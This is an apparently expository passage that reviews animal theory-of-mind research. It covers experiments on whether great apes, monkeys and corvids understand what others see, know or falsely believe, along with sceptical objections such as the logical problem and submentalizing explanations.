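Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli (2002), in *Do Chimpanzees Know What Each Other See?*, tried to repeat the result with seven chimpanzees from Povinelli's laboratory. The subordinates again tended to end up with the hidden food. But this could happen even if they knew nothing about seeing, because the dominant usually takes the piece in the open and leaves the other one. The subordinates showed no reliable preference for the hidden piece in which one they tried to get first, which is the more important measure.

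Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli also criticised how Hare and his colleagues had recorded first choices. Two experimenters had watched each trial and agreed on which way the subordinate seemed to be heading, with no video for anyone else to check. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli instead recorded which piece of food the subordinate reached for, because their chimpanzees often walked right over one piece on the way to the dominant's door.

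They had an alternative explanation for any preference for hidden food. Subordinate chimpanzees often feed near walls and other structures, away from dominants, so they might be drawn to food beside a barrier whether or not the barrier hides it. When the experimenters turned the barrier sideways so that both animals could see the food, the subordinates seemed to favour the piece beside it. But the preference was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057) and didn't reappear when the experiment was repeated, so the evidence for this explanation was hardly better than the evidence for the one they were criticising.

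The replication also used a smaller room than the original, and its pieces of food were closer together because of a mistake in an early version of Hare's paper. These differences may have mattered. In a 2007 experiment, subordinates again went for the hidden food, but only in some arrangements of the space. If a dominant can quickly reach either piece, a subordinate may gain little by going first for the one the dominant can't see.

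### The logical problem

Suppose subordinates do prefer hidden food. Povinelli and Vonk argue that this still wouldn't show that they understand seeing. Derek Penn and Povinelli made a similar argument in 2007, and the philosopher Robert Lurz has called it the logical problem. It goes roughly like this:

1. A chimpanzee can't observe another's seeing directly. It has to infer it from an observable cue, such as a clear line from the dominant's eyes to the food.
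2. If it attributes seeing to the dominant, it uses this to predict behaviour, such as the dominant going for the food.
3. A chimpanzee that linked the clear line directly to the behaviour would make the same prediction without attributing seeing.
4. Chimpanzees could have acquired this link through experience or evolution.

Therefore, a correct prediction doesn't show that the chimpanzee attributed seeing.

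Adding control conditions doesn't solve the problem if the chimpanzee can still tell the conditions apart by a familiar cue. Penn and Povinelli grant that tracking lines of gaze across all the published experiments takes sophisticated thinking, but they still count it as reading behaviour rather than minds. Lurz accepts that the existing experiments had this problem but thinks better ones could avoid it.

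Povinelli and Vonk also think an explanation that doesn't credit chimpanzees with a concept of seeing is simpler. They argue that a chimpanzee that attributes seeing must already have a concept of the relevant behaviour, so a concept of seeing is unnecessary. This doesn't seem to follow, because a chimpanzee has to notice the dominant's line of gaze to infer that it sees the food, but doesn't need to have already learned how others behave when they have a clear line of gaze to something. It could work that out from what it knows about seeing.

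### One idea or many rules?

Defenders of mindreading reply, as they do about goals, that a single understanding of seeing is more plausible than a growing list of behaviour rules. Karg, Schmelz and colleagues (2015), in *The goggles experiment*, mention several results that such a list would have to cover. For example, chimpanzees followed a person's gaze on about 60% of trials when she looked through a window, but on only about 30% when she looked at an opaque barrier. In another experiment, they preferred to reach for food through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one, but only when a human competitor was present. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, complain that behaviour-rule explanations feel ad hoc, especially since there is rarely evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn each rule.

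To illustrate Bennett's point about complexity, suppose five cues to what someone can see each affect four things a chimpanzee might do, such as hiding or stealing food. Connecting every cue directly to every response takes 20 links. If the chimpanzee instead uses the cues to judge whether someone can see the food, and uses that judgement to choose among the four responses, it needs only nine.

But the judgement in the middle doesn't have to be about a mind. Povinelli and Vonk think chimpanzees form general categories of behaviour, not that they learn each response separately. A category such as "has a clear line to the food" would save as many links as "sees the food", so the reply works well against a long list of unrelated rules but not against a single good category. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has argued that working out lines of gaze in all these situations would be as demanding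 as mindreading. Lurz thinks animals routinely combine cues this way when they perceive their surroundings.

### Does the objection prove too much?

Buckner argued in 2014 that the logical problem is a special case of a much more general one. A chimpanzee recognises a fig only by the light and smell that reach it from the fig, so anything it does next could in principle be a response to that light and smell. By the same reasoning, we should never say that a chimpanzee represents figs, only that it represents patterns of colour and smell. The argument would apply equally to people.

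That seems right as an objection to the first three premises, but it doesn't show that chimpanzees represent seeing. With figs, we can learn more by changing the cues. If a chimpanzee learns that some good-looking figs are wax and stops trying to eat them, it seems to care about figs rather than a certain shape and colour. A comparable test for seeing would check whether a chimpanzee stops relying on a familiar cue when it has reason to think the cue no longer goes with seeing. Buckner himself concluded that the two sides disagree about what representation requires, and that they should either settle this or stop using the word "representation".

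Marta Halina, another philosopher, replied in 2015 that the logical problem is a version of the "theoretician's dilemma" from the philosophy of science. Scientists use unobservable things, such as electrons, to connect one set of observations with another. Someone could always drop the electrons and connect the observations directly, but physicists can have evidence for electrons without ruling that out. Halina thinks the same is true of psychologists and mindreading.

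Experiments can favour one hypothesis over another without ruling out every alternative. The claim that chimpanzees are using some behaviour rule predicts nothing until the sceptic specifies the rule, and a sceptic who chooses it after seeing the results gets little credit for fitting them. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli did better, because they proposed that subordinates like food near structures and then tested it. Halina's reply makes the fourth premise the most important. Asking whether these chimpanzees are likely to have a particular rule is more useful than asking whether someone could invent a rule that fits.

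### Heyes's goggles

In 1998, Cecilia Heyes proposed an experiment in which chimpanzees would have no suitable rule to use. In her design, a chimpanzee tries on two pairs of goggles with mirrored lenses that look the same from the outside, except that one pair has red rims and the other has blue. It can see through the blue pair but not the red pair. It never watches anyone else wear either pair. Two people then put on one pair each, and the chimpanzee can beg from one of them. If it understands seeing, it should choose the person wearing the blue pair.

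Povinelli and Vonk, who describe a version with coloured buckets, explain why this should work. The colour is arbitrary, so evolution can't have prepared chimpanzees for it, and the chimpanzee hasn't had a chance to learn how people behave when they wear each colour. Both people's lines of gaze also look equally blocked to the chimpanzee. To choose correctly, it has to apply its own experience of wearing the goggles to somebody else. Povinelli and Vonk wrote that if a chimpanzee passed, they could be "highly confident" that it was thinking partly in terms of seeing.

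Povinelli's group tried this with buckets with opaque or see-through visors, and the chimpanzees failed. Karg and colleagues then ran two experiments at a sanctuary in Uganda.

In the first experiment, 25 chimpanzees looked at toys and fruit through a mask that an experimenter held in front of their eyes. One mask was opaque. The other contained fly screen, which looked opaque against a dark surface but was see-through up close. The experimenter then held a mask to her own face and turned towards one of two cameras. She always used an opaque mask for this, so the chimpanzees could tell the masks apart only by their coloured frames. They looked at the correct camera on about 60% of trials, whichever mask they had experienced. By contrast, in an earlier, similar experiment with blindfolds, 18-month-olds followed an adult's gaze less if they had found that they couldn't see through the blindfold.

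Karg and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may follow head turns too automatically for this test to reveal what they understand. The researchers therefore tried a competitive version with two boxes of food and 18 chimpanzees, 17 of them from the first experiment. The experimenter sat opposite the chimpanzee and pulled the food away if she saw its hand in a box.

Before each trial, the chimpanzee saw that one box had an opaque lid and the other had a see-through lid made of fly screen. With the lids closed, both looked opaque from the chimpanzee's side, but the experimenter could still see through the screen from hers. To steal without being seen, the chimpanzee had to choose the box with the opaque lid. It had to remember which lid was which, by position or frame, and work out that the experimenter could see through the screen.

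### How much does 56% show?

The chimpanzees chose the box with the opaque lid about 56% of the time. In 24 trials, this is between one and two more correct choices than expected from guessing. The result was statistically significant for the group. Six chimpanzees scored above 50% both in this test and in an easier one with a visibly transparent lid, but none of them individually did significantly better than chance. Surprisingly, the group did no better in the easier test.

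A chimpanzee could have learned to avoid the fly screen because it lost food whenever it chose that box. Karg and colleagues found no improvement between the first and second sessions, which counts against this, though such a small effect would make gradual learning hard to detect. They also found no preference for the opaque lid when the experimenter left the room, but that control used the transparent lid, so we don't know whether the chimpanzees would have avoided the fly screen with nobody watching.

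The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Heyes and Povinelli among the sceptics who remain unconvinced by experiments of this kind. Their doubts are consistent with Heyes having proposed the test and Povinelli having helped to refine it, because nobody had carried out the original goggles test exactly, and a small preference after two failures is weaker than the clear result they had imagined.

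Some objections would apply even to a clearer result. In 2005, the philosopher Kristin Andrews pointed out that a chimpanzee might learn from wearing goggles that it can't do much in the red ones. It could then expect a person in red goggles not to do much either, without thinking about what she sees. This objection is harder to apply to Karg's boxes, since the chimpanzees never wore the lids. But they may have learned which lid they could see through, and could then avoid the box where nothing would block the line from the experimenter's eyes to their hand.

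*Submentalizing or Mentalizing in a Level 1 Perspective-Taking Task* raises a related concern about people's experience with barriers and offers a way to address it. Its participants used two telescopes with transparent lenses, one of which made an object at a certain distance invisible. Someone looking through that telescope can see the scene but not the object, so knowing whether the lenses are transparent isn't enough to work out whether that person sees the object.

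Researchers have tried mirrors with chimpanzees. In *Chimpanzees gesture to humans in mirrors* (2018), Lurz and his colleagues had an experimenter turn away from the chimpanzee, so that there was no direct line between their eyes. The chimpanzees made more visual gestures if the experimenter could see them in a mirror than if she couldn't. This is good evidence against the rule that others respond only when their eyes point straight at you. But the chimpanzees had previous experience with mirrors, and could have learned that it is worth gesturing when a person's face is visible in one. A mirror therefore doesn't necessarily have the advantage of Heyes's goggles, which the chimpanzee has never seen anyone else use. (Other researchers have used related methods to test ravens and to test whether apes understand false beliefs.)

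Some researchers doubt that chimpanzees know what others can and can't see, so *Differing views*, by Karg and other researchers, goes too far in calling this undisputed. But the disagreement has narrowed. Hardly anyone now thinks that chimpanzees respond only to the direction a body is facing. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether they understand seeing as something that happens in a mind, or only as an unobstructed path between an individual and an object.

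Csibra argued in 1998 that even a successful goggles test couldn't settle whether chimpanzees understand what others see, because a chimpanzee might think of its own seeing as an unobstructed path too. He wanted evidence that animals understand that seeing leaves an individual with a representation of the world. A subordinate can avoid food in a dominant's view without understanding this, but it would need that understanding to predict where the dominant will search after someone moves the food without the dominant seeing.

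## Do apes understand ignorance and false belief?

An ape would have to do roughly what children do in Maxi's test to predict where someone will look for food that was moved while they weren't looking. Psychologists had adapted the test for apes by the end of the 1990s, but no ape convincingly passed a version of it until 2016.

In a 1999 experiment by Josep Call and Michael Tomasello, one person hid a reward in one of two boxes without letting the ape see which. A helper who saw the hiding marked the correct box with a wooden block. In the test, the helper left right after the hiding, and the hider swapped the boxes. The helper then came back and marked the wrong box, so the ape should have chosen the unmarked one. Five-year-old children did this, but four-year-olds, chimpanzees and orangutans didn't.

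Chimpanzees often miss helpful signals from people. In *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026), nine chimpanzees could use a person's pointing to find food, but only if the person also called their names and made chimpanzee food calls. Such inattention can't easily explain the 1999 failure, because the apes could use the block as a clue, choosing correctly when the helper watched the swap and marked the right box.

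Later experiments replaced the helper with a competitor, who had not seen a swap and reached for the wrong container. Apes failed this test too, and chimpanzees also failed when competing against other chimpanzees. Krachun, Carpenter and colleagues (2010) suspected that competition might provoke hasty choices, so in *A New Change-of-Contents False Belief Test* they designed a test in which nobody competed for the food or pointed it out.

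Five chimpanzees learned that an experimenter always hid grapes in a blue container and banana slices in a white one. She first put the fruit in a small yellow box, then hid the box in the matching container. In some test trials, she put a grape in the yellow box and left the room, and a second experimenter secretly swapped the grape for banana. The first experimenter then returned and put the box in the blue container. The chimpanzees chose the correct container on 30% of these trials, compared with nearly 80% when she had watched the swap. They did no better after experiencing a similar trick themselves, or when the experimenter stayed in the room with her back turned.

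The chimpanzees had needed an average of 25 sessions of twelve trials each to learn where each fruit went. If they just kept applying what they had learned to whatever was now in the yellow box, they would be right when the experimenter had seen the swap and wrong when she hadn't. Krachun and colleagues doubt that the chimpanzees chose automatically, because the animals usually looked back and forth between the containers first. But a chimpanzee could hesitate between two containers without considering what the experimenter believed.

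### King Kong in the haystack

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Krupenye, Kano and colleagues tested apes without training them or asking them to make choices. They adapted the 2007 infant test with the two windows, showing chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a filmed fight to keep them interested and recording where they looked.

In one film shown to apes, someone in a King Kong suit hits a man on the back and hides in one of two haystacks. The man fetches a stick and hits the haystack that Kong is in. The same thing then happens with the other haystack. In the test, Kong hides in one haystack, moves to the other, and runs away while the man is indoors getting his stick. In one version the man sees Kong change haystacks, and in the other he has already left. He comes back and walks towards a point midway between the haystacks.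 The film ends before he hits either, so the apes never see what a mistaken person does.

Forty apes watched this film, and thirty of them looked at one of the haystacks as the man approached. Twenty of those thirty looked first at the correct haystack, the one where the man should have thought Kong was, but this result was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.098). In a second film, Kong steals a stone from the man and hides it under one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the correct box (*p* = 0.016). Among the 29 apes that watched both films, correct first looks outnumbered incorrect ones (*p* = 0.001).

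The evidence is weaker than it looks from the last figure. When the researchers later showed each ape the version of the haystack film it had not yet seen, 19 of 31 looked at the correct haystack first, which could easily be chance. The apes also did not reliably look ahead to the correct place in the opening rounds, when the man knew where Kong or the stone was. Krupenye and colleagues suggest that some apes needed those rounds to learn what the story was about. The overall result held when they left out the apes that had never looked ahead correctly in the second opening round.

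### A semicircle instead of a man

Cecilia Heyes offered a submentalising explanation. The man in the second film wore a bright green shirt, and when the shirt was last on screen, the stone was in one of the boxes. The apes might have associated the shirt with that box and looked at the box when the shirt reappeared.

To test this, Krupenye, Kano and colleagues (2017) remade the film with a green semicircle in place of the man and a grey triangle in place of Kong (*A test of the submentalizing hypothesis*). The table shows how many apes looked first at the place where Kong or the stone had been when the man or semicircle left.

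| Film | Object changed places before the man or semicircle left | Object changed places afterwards | Apes that looked at neither place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kong in the haystacks | 10 of 14 | 10 of 16 | 10 of 40 |
| Stone under the boxes | 8 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 8 of 30 |
| Stone under the boxes, with shapes | 6 of 11 | 8 of 11 | 21 of 43 |

The apes followed the events closely in the film with the shapes but showed no significant preference for either box. Krupenye and colleagues conclude that memory cues are not enough to explain the original result. But 14 of 22 apes still looked first at the box that Heyes's account predicts, only three fewer than in the film with the man. Such a small difference could easily arise by chance, so the control makes her explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

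Apes might also be using a rule that people look for things where they last saw them, and this explanation is harder to rule out. Krupenye and colleagues acknowledge that the rule could in principle explain success in any test where an object changes places. They reply mainly that it can't explain everything else apes do in mindreading experiments.

### Helping with a locked box

*Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task* (Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues, 2017) gave 34 apes a version of the test in which infants helped a man struggling with a box. The man put an object in one of two boxes, and an assistant moved it to the other. The man tugged at the first box, then pushed both boxes towards the ape, which had learned to unlock them by sliding the bolts. The ape got a grape whichever box it unlocked.

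When the man had not seen the object being moved, the apes unlocked the box that held it on 76.5% of trials. When he had seen the move, they did so on 53.1%, about the rate expected by chance. Like a group of sixteen-month-olds, but unlike the eighteen-month-olds, the apes didn't seem to conclude that a man who tugs at a box he knows is empty wants something other than the object.

Like the infants, the apes might have fetched the object only because they thought the man didn't know where it was, so Buttelmann and colleagues ran a second experiment. In one condition, the man left while the assistant was still holding the object, so he had no particular belief about which box it was in. The apes chose the object's box half the time, compared with 72% when he had seen it put in the box he later tugged at.

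This is good evidence that the apes weren't just fetching things for anyone who seemed uninformed. But Kristin Andrews points out that they could have succeeded by understanding that people look for things where they left them. If a man tugs at the box where he left an object, he probably wants the object. An ape could infer that goal without attributing a belief to him. This explanation also fits the second experiment, because a man who never saw the object go into a box gives the ape no such clue.

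Andrews's explanation still credits apes with understanding something about the man's mind, but not with understanding how he thinks about the object. To attribute a belief, an observer has to allow for someone like Heinz, who didn't know the die was also an eraser. In Andrews's explanation, the ape only has to keep track of an object, a place and a person who wants the object.

### Seeing through the barrier

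In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues (2019) combined the film about the stone with Heyes's goggles test. First, 47 apes encountered a cloth barrier decorated with red and green tinsel. The cloth was opaque for about half of them. For the others it was a mesh that looked the same from a distance but that they could see through up close.

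All the apes then watched the same film. The man sees Kong put the stone under one box, then hides behind the barrier with his legs showing. Kong moves the stone to the other box, then takes it away. An ape that thinks the barrier is opaque should expect the man to search the box where he last saw the stone, while an ape that thinks he can see through the barrier has no reason to expect him to search either box.

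The researchers gave each ape a score for how it divided its looking time while the man reached between the boxes:

score = (time on original box − time on other box) / (time on both)

An ape that looked at the original box for two seconds and the other for one second would score 1/3. Among the 30 apes that looked at either box, those that had experienced the opaque barrier scored significantly higher than those that had experienced the mesh (*p* = 0.033). Only the opaque-barrier group favoured the original box.

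First looks, the main measure in 2016, showed no such effect. Only seven of the 13 apes in the opaque group looked at the original box first. The 2016 haystack film hadn't produced a reliable effect on looking time either, so only the original film about the stone had given a clear result on both measures. The researchers first used black barriers at one site, but switched to white because one chimpanzee was afraid of the black ones and the black mesh was harder to see through. They analysed only the trials with white barriers. These were sensible reasons, but a single *p*-value of 0.033 would be more convincing if the researchers had settled the procedure in advance.

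If the result holds up, it answers a simple version of the behaviour-rule objection. Both groups saw the man do the same things, and none of the apes had seen anyone else use the barrier. But an ape could have learned whether the barrier blocks the line between a viewer and an object, and combined this with the rule about where people search. The experiment is therefore better evidence about whether apes can work out what someone has seen than about whether they attribute beliefs. Kano and colleagues accept that the apes may also have used a minimal system of the kind Butterfill and Apperly propose.

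### Knowledge without belief

In *Knowledge before belief* (2020), Phillips and colleagues argue that non-human primates attribute knowledge to others, but not belief. This would explain why apes are good at judging what a competitor has seen but have failed many false-belief tests.

In *Actual Knowledge*, their response to commentators, Phillips and colleagues argue that attributing knowledge is simpler than attributing belief, because only belief requires the observer to build a second picture of the world. This would explain how an animal could attribute knowledge without belief, even though we usually suppose that people believe whatever they know.

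They support this with a 2019 experiment by Horschler, Santos and MacLean. Monkeys saw an experimenter watch a piece of fruit move into one of two containers. While a screen blocked her view, either the fruit came out and went back in, or the container moved off the fruit and back over it. Either way, everything ended up where she had last seen it. The monkeys expected her to reach for the fruit if only the container had moved, but not if the fruit had moved.

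The difference would be puzzling if the monkeys were attributing beliefs, because the person reaching for the fruit has the same true belief about it in both conditions. Phillips and colleagues think that once the fruit has moved in secret, the monkeys no longer regard her as knowing where it is, since she would be right only by luck. The result also counts against the idea that these monkeys expect people to search wherever they last saw something, because they would then expect her to reach into the same container both times.

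The results from apes that watched the Kong films are a problem for this view. The man doesn't know where Kong is, so an observer that attributes only knowledge should be unable to predict which haystack he will hit. If apes look at a particular one, they must be using something more, such as an attributed belief or registration, or a rule about where people search. It would help to give apes the test with the moving fruit. If they expected the experimenter to reach for the fruit even after it had moved in secret, they would be doing something these monkeys didn't.

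### Three bonobos and three cups

An ape that doesn't attribute false beliefs might still understand that someone doesn't know something. *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners* (Townrow and Krupenye, 2025) tested this with three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco.

Each bonobo sat across a table from Luke Townrow and watched a second experimenter hide food under one of three cups. If Townrow turned over the right cup, the bonobo got the food. A barrier stood between Townrow and the cups during the hiding. It had a window in knowledge trials and was opaque in ignorance trials. In both, he waited ten seconds afterwards, looked at the cups and asked aloud where the food was, so his behaviour gave no hint of whether he had seen the food being hidden.

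Over 24 trials of each kind, the bonobos pointed sooner when Townrow hadn't seen the hiding, and the odds that they would point at all were about three and a half times as high. When they pointed, they usually chose the right cup. Kanzi was especially insistent, and Scientific American's *Bonobos Can Tell When a Human Doesn’t Know Something* describes him repeatedly pointing and tapping to get Townrow's attention. Nyota also pointed more for an uninformed partner than when nobody was there, which suggests that he wasn't just reaching for the food.

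Earlier experiments had mostly tested whether apes respond to what others know, for instance by avoiding food that a competitor has seen. An ape can do that without understanding ignorance, but Townrow and Krupenye argue that the bonobos noticed that their partner lacked information they themselves had, and acted on it.

### Had the bonobos learned when to point?

Tauzin (2025), in *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes*, objects that the test didn't meet Dennett's requirement of being new to the bonobos. Before and during the experiment, they had many practice trials in which Townrow watched the hiding and found the food without help. They could have learned that pointing was unnecessary on such trials and applied this to the knowledge trials. On ignorance trials, a bonobo that didn't point got the food only a third of the time, since Townrow had to guess among three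 cups. The bonobos may also have learned from years of contact with people that pointing tends to bring food.

These bonobos had experience of this kind. *Mental representation of the locations and identities of multiple hidden agents*, which describes earlier work with Kanzi at the same centre in Iowa, notes that the bonobos there regularly take part in cognitive tests. In that work, Kanzi learned to point at whichever person appeared in a photograph.

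Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos' behaviour changed over the test sessions. This is evidence against learning during the test, but the bonobos could still have learned before it. Townrow and Krupenye also stress that the bonobos seldom pointed in the practice trials, but Tauzin's explanation predicts this.

The barriers provide a better answer to Tauzin. Practice trials had no barrier, while both kinds of test trial did. To apply their training to the right trials, the bonobos had to treat a barrier with a window like no barrier, and an opaque one differently. So even if Tauzin is right about the training, the bonobos were probably sensitive to whether Townrow had a clear view of the cups.

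Tauzin's own experiments required apes and human infants to change how they pointed in a new situation, so that neither could rely on prior practice. Both could do this, but only the infants did it to give an uninformed or mistaken partner more relevant information. He concludes that using mindreading to communicate may be unique to humans. But an ape might notice that a partner is uninformed without inventing a better way to point, so both results could be right.

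### Not knowing whether he knows

Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence what Townrow did, but doubt that the bonobos thought of him as ignorant. They imagine that a witch has chained you up in a dungeon and left the key outside the window. If a stranger walked past, you would bang on the window and point at the key, even with no idea what the stranger knew. A bonobo with no view about what Townrow knows could likewise point because doing so makes him more likely to pick the right cup.

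On this account, the bonobos attribute knowledge to Townrow when he looks through the window, so they don't point. When the barrier is opaque, they attribute neither knowledge nor ignorance to him. This fits the knowledge-first view, because an observer can fail to attribute knowledge to someone without having a concept of ignorance.

In their *Reply to Royka and Santos* (2025), Townrow and Krupenye agree that their experiment can't rule this out. They think it more likely that the bonobos expected an uninformed partner to miss the food, partly because other studies suggest that apes can track beliefs. But the studies they cite include the films about Kong and the helping test, which also have simpler explanations.

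Royka and Santos suggest testing whether apes make specific predictions about an ignorant person. If a partner who hasn't seen the hiding picks the right one of fifty containers on the first try, an ape that thinks the partner is ignorant should be surprised, because a guess would succeed only 2% of the time. It shouldn't be surprised if the partner watched the hiding. An ape with no view about what the uninformed partner knows has no reason to be surprised in either case. Researchers could also test whether apes expect an ignorant person to look for information before choosing.

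This wouldn't answer Tauzin's objection, since an ape could have learned that people who don't see something being hidden usually choose badly. One way to address the objection would be to repeat the pointing test with Kano's barriers. If two barriers looked the same from where the bonobo sat, and it knew only from its own experience which one people can see through, it couldn't learn from its practice trials when to point.

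False belief needs a different test. Kano and colleagues propose testing whether apes can predict what someone will do after mistaking one object for another, as with the toy that was red on one side and blue on the other. Apes couldn't pass by using a rule about where people last saw things, or by using the minimal system. If they passed, it would be much harder to maintain that they attribute only knowledge to others.

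In experiments published in February 2026, Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye found that Kanzi, a bonobo, could follow the location of imaginary juice and tell real grapes from pretend ones. He seems to have kept an imagined situation in mind without confusing it with the real one. But Kanzi had learned to communicate with symbols, so other bonobos may not be able to do the same. He also didn't have to attribute the idea of the juice to anyone else.

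## What do food-hiding birds and dogs understand about being watched?

Experimenters must work to give an ape a reason to care what someone else has seen. Birds of the crow family, or corvids, have a reason whenever they hide food, because any bird that watches them may steal it later.

Jays and ravens store spare food to eat later, which biologists call caching. They also remember where they have seen other birds hide food, and steal it once the owner has left. Scrub-jays protect their caches in several ways, which Brecht, Ostojić and colleagues (2018) summarise in *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays*. If another bird is watching, they prefer to cache in the shade, behind a barrier or far from the onlooker. If they can't keep the place secret, they often wait until the onlooker has gone and then re-cache the food somewhere new.

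Eurasian jays also cache farther away when another bird is watching. The jays in *Caching at a distance* (2016) didn't move away from an onlooker when they were eating powdered food, which they couldn't cache. This suggests that they don't just dislike having company near their food.

### It takes a thief

In 2001, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton reported an experiment in which seven scrub-jays hid worms in ice-cube trays. Each jay filled one tray while another bird watched from the next cage, and a different tray in private. A few hours later it got both trays back with nobody watching. The jays took out and hid again a larger proportion of the worms from the tray they had filled while being watched than from the one they had filled in private.

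The jays were alone when they moved the worms, so they can't have been reacting to another bird's gaze at that moment. But they had seen the onlooker earlier, and may have learned to move any food they hid while another bird was watching.

In *An avian perspective on simulating other minds*, Emery and Clayton (2016) say the experiment's most intriguing result was that jays re-cached their worms only if they had stolen other birds' food in an earlier experiment. They call this experience projection, because a jay that has stolen food seems to use that experience to anticipate what an onlooker might do.

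In 2006, Joanna Dally, Emery and Clayton reported that scrub-jays also keep track of which onlooker has seen what. A jay filled one tray in front of one bird and another tray in front of a different bird. When the jay got its trays back with one of these birds present, it mostly moved the food that bird had seen it hide. A general rule such as "move food after company" wouldn't produce this pattern, but a jay could produce it by linking each onlooker to a tray, without thinking about what the onlooker knows.

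### A bird that forgets it was watched

Both explanations assume that the jay remembers whether another bird was present, but *Corvid Re-Caching without ‘Theory of Mind’* (Van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk, 2012) showed that it might not need to. The paper describes a computer model of a "virtual bird" that remembers where it has cached and recovered food, but not who was there. In the model, stress makes the bird cache and re-cache more. The bird becomes stressed when it fails to find a worm it is searching for and when other birds are watching, and dominant onlookers cause more stress than subordinate ones.

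Suppose the virtual bird hides ten worms with an onlooker present. The stress makes it move four of them straight away, so it has now used fourteen hiding places, but only ten hold a worm. When it comes back alone, it confuses old places with new ones and searches some empty ones. These failures cause more stress, so it starts moving worms again. A bird that hid its worms in private has fewer empty places to search by mistake, so it has less reason to move anything.

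The virtual birds re-cached more if another bird had been present when they cached than if they had been alone, as the real jays had. They also re-cached more after a dominant bird had watched them than after a subordinate one had, as the real jays had in another experiment by Dally and her colleagues. Van der Vaart and colleagues had adjusted three settings to make the model fit the jays, but they used the same settings for both experiments. The model also needs only one learned rule, a preference for caching far from others, so it avoids the complaint that sceptics invent a new behaviour rule for each result.

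It is less good at explaining the finding about which bird saw which tray. Van der Vaart and colleagues suggest that seeing a particular onlooker again may remind the jay of the stress it felt while filling that tray. This is possible, but the jay then has to remember who was there, which the original virtual bird did not. To explain the effect of stealing, they suggest that only thieves have learned that trays can move from one cage to another. A jay that hasn't learned this would have no reason to find a neighbour behind wire stressful.

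One of the model's testable predictions was that any source of stress should increase caching. James Thom and Clayton tested this in 2013. Their scrub-jays again tended to move food that another bird had watched them hide, but Thom and Clayton found no evidence that stress made jays cache more. This is a serious problem for the model, because the rest of its explanation depends on that effect.

### A hole in the wall

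*Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner, 2016) tested whether a corvid can work out that another bird might see it when there is no gaze to notice or remember. Neither the 2001 experiment nor the model settles this question. The 2016 experiment resembles Heyes's goggles test because the ravens had to apply their own experience of seeing through something to another individual.

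Bugnyar and colleagues tested ravens in two rooms separated by a wooden wall. The wall had two windows with covers, and each cover had a peephole two centimetres wide. The researchers first kept the peepholes shut and recorded how each raven hid food with other ravens next door. When the windows were open, the ravens hid their food quickly and seldom went back to improve the hiding place. When the windows were covered, they hid it more slowly, though they could still hear the other ravens.

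The ravens then learned to use a peephole. A person in the next room called each raven by name, showed it a piece of cheese through the hole and buried the cheese in sand while the raven looked through. The raven could then go next door and dig it up. One of the ten was afraid of the holes and took no further part.

In the test, the windows were covered and one peephole was open. The next room was empty, but a hidden loudspeaker played sounds that Bugnyar and colleagues had recorded from a raven there. The nine ravens finished their caches faster than they had with the windows covered and the peepholes shut (*p* = 0.012), and went back to improve them less often (*p* = 0.024). This was roughly how they behaved when other ravens could see them.

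| Possible behaviour rule | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| Hurry when another raven is facing you | No other raven was in view |
| Hurry where you have seen a raven watching before | The ravens had never seen another raven at a peephole |
| Hurry when you can hear ravens | They took their time when they heard ravens and the peepholes were shut |
| Hurry when a peephole is open | They had never cached near an open peephole before |
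| Be cautious when something is strange | They still went back to look at their caches about as often as usual |

The evidence against the last three rules would be stronger if Bugnyar and colleagues had also tested the ravens with an open peephole and silence, and with the recording and both peepholes shut. The ravens heard live birds when the peepholes were shut and a recording when one was open, so a raven that noticed the difference might have found the recording unsettling. Emery and Clayton raise a similar worry, and add that the holes were low enough for the ravens to look through and perhaps see that nobody was there.

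Emery and Clayton's other main criticism is that caching quickly is not a typical way of protecting food. A raven that understood the peephole could have cached beside the wall, where it couldn't be seen through the hole. On average, the ravens made 2.78 caches out of view and 1.78 in view, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Abdai and Miklósi (2022), in *After 150 years of watching*, question the use of taking another bird's perspective without working out what that bird can see. Bugnyar and colleagues accept that this limits what the ravens understood, but note that nobody knows how well adult humans would do.

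The ravens never looked through the hole from the other room into the one where they cached, because the researchers shut the peepholes after each training session. So they couldn't rely on remembering that the caching room was visible from next door, and had to work out that if they could see somebody through the hole, somebody could see them. But they had also learned that a person who handled food could be behind an open hole, and this might have been enough to make them hurry. As with the chimpanzees, the ravens may have understood only that there was a clear path to the food.

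### Hiding what the thief doesn't want

A jay can protect its food better if it knows what a thief wants as well as what the thief can see. Ostojić, Legg and colleagues (2017), in *Current desires of conspecific observers affect cache-protection strategies*, let one jay eat its fill of one food, which makes jays less keen on that food but not on others. They then gave another jay two foods to hide while the first one watched. The sixteen jays that hid food, nine California scrub-jays and seven Eurasian jays, hid relatively more of the food the watching jay had eaten its fill of.

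The jays did this even if they hadn't seen what the onlooker had eaten, so they must have responded to something in its behaviour while they cached, perhaps how it looked at each food. Ostojić and colleagues conclude that this kind of protection doesn't require a jay to attribute desires. By contrast, in a 2013 experiment, male Eurasian jays adjusted the food they gave their mates only if they had seen what the mates had eaten. That fits better with the males attributing a desire to their mates, although they could have learned that birds eat less of what they have just had.

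Later attempts to repeat some of these results failed. In 2014, Legg and Clayton reported that Eurasian jays put more of their food behind an opaque barrier when another bird was present. Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) set out to test whether jays could combine what an onlooker sees with what it wants. Their five experiments, published as *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, included a direct repeat of the barrier study. In that repeat, the typical jay put 50% of its food out of view when watched and 44% when alone, which is not a reliable difference. None of the five experiments found a significant effect of what the onlooker could see or wanted.

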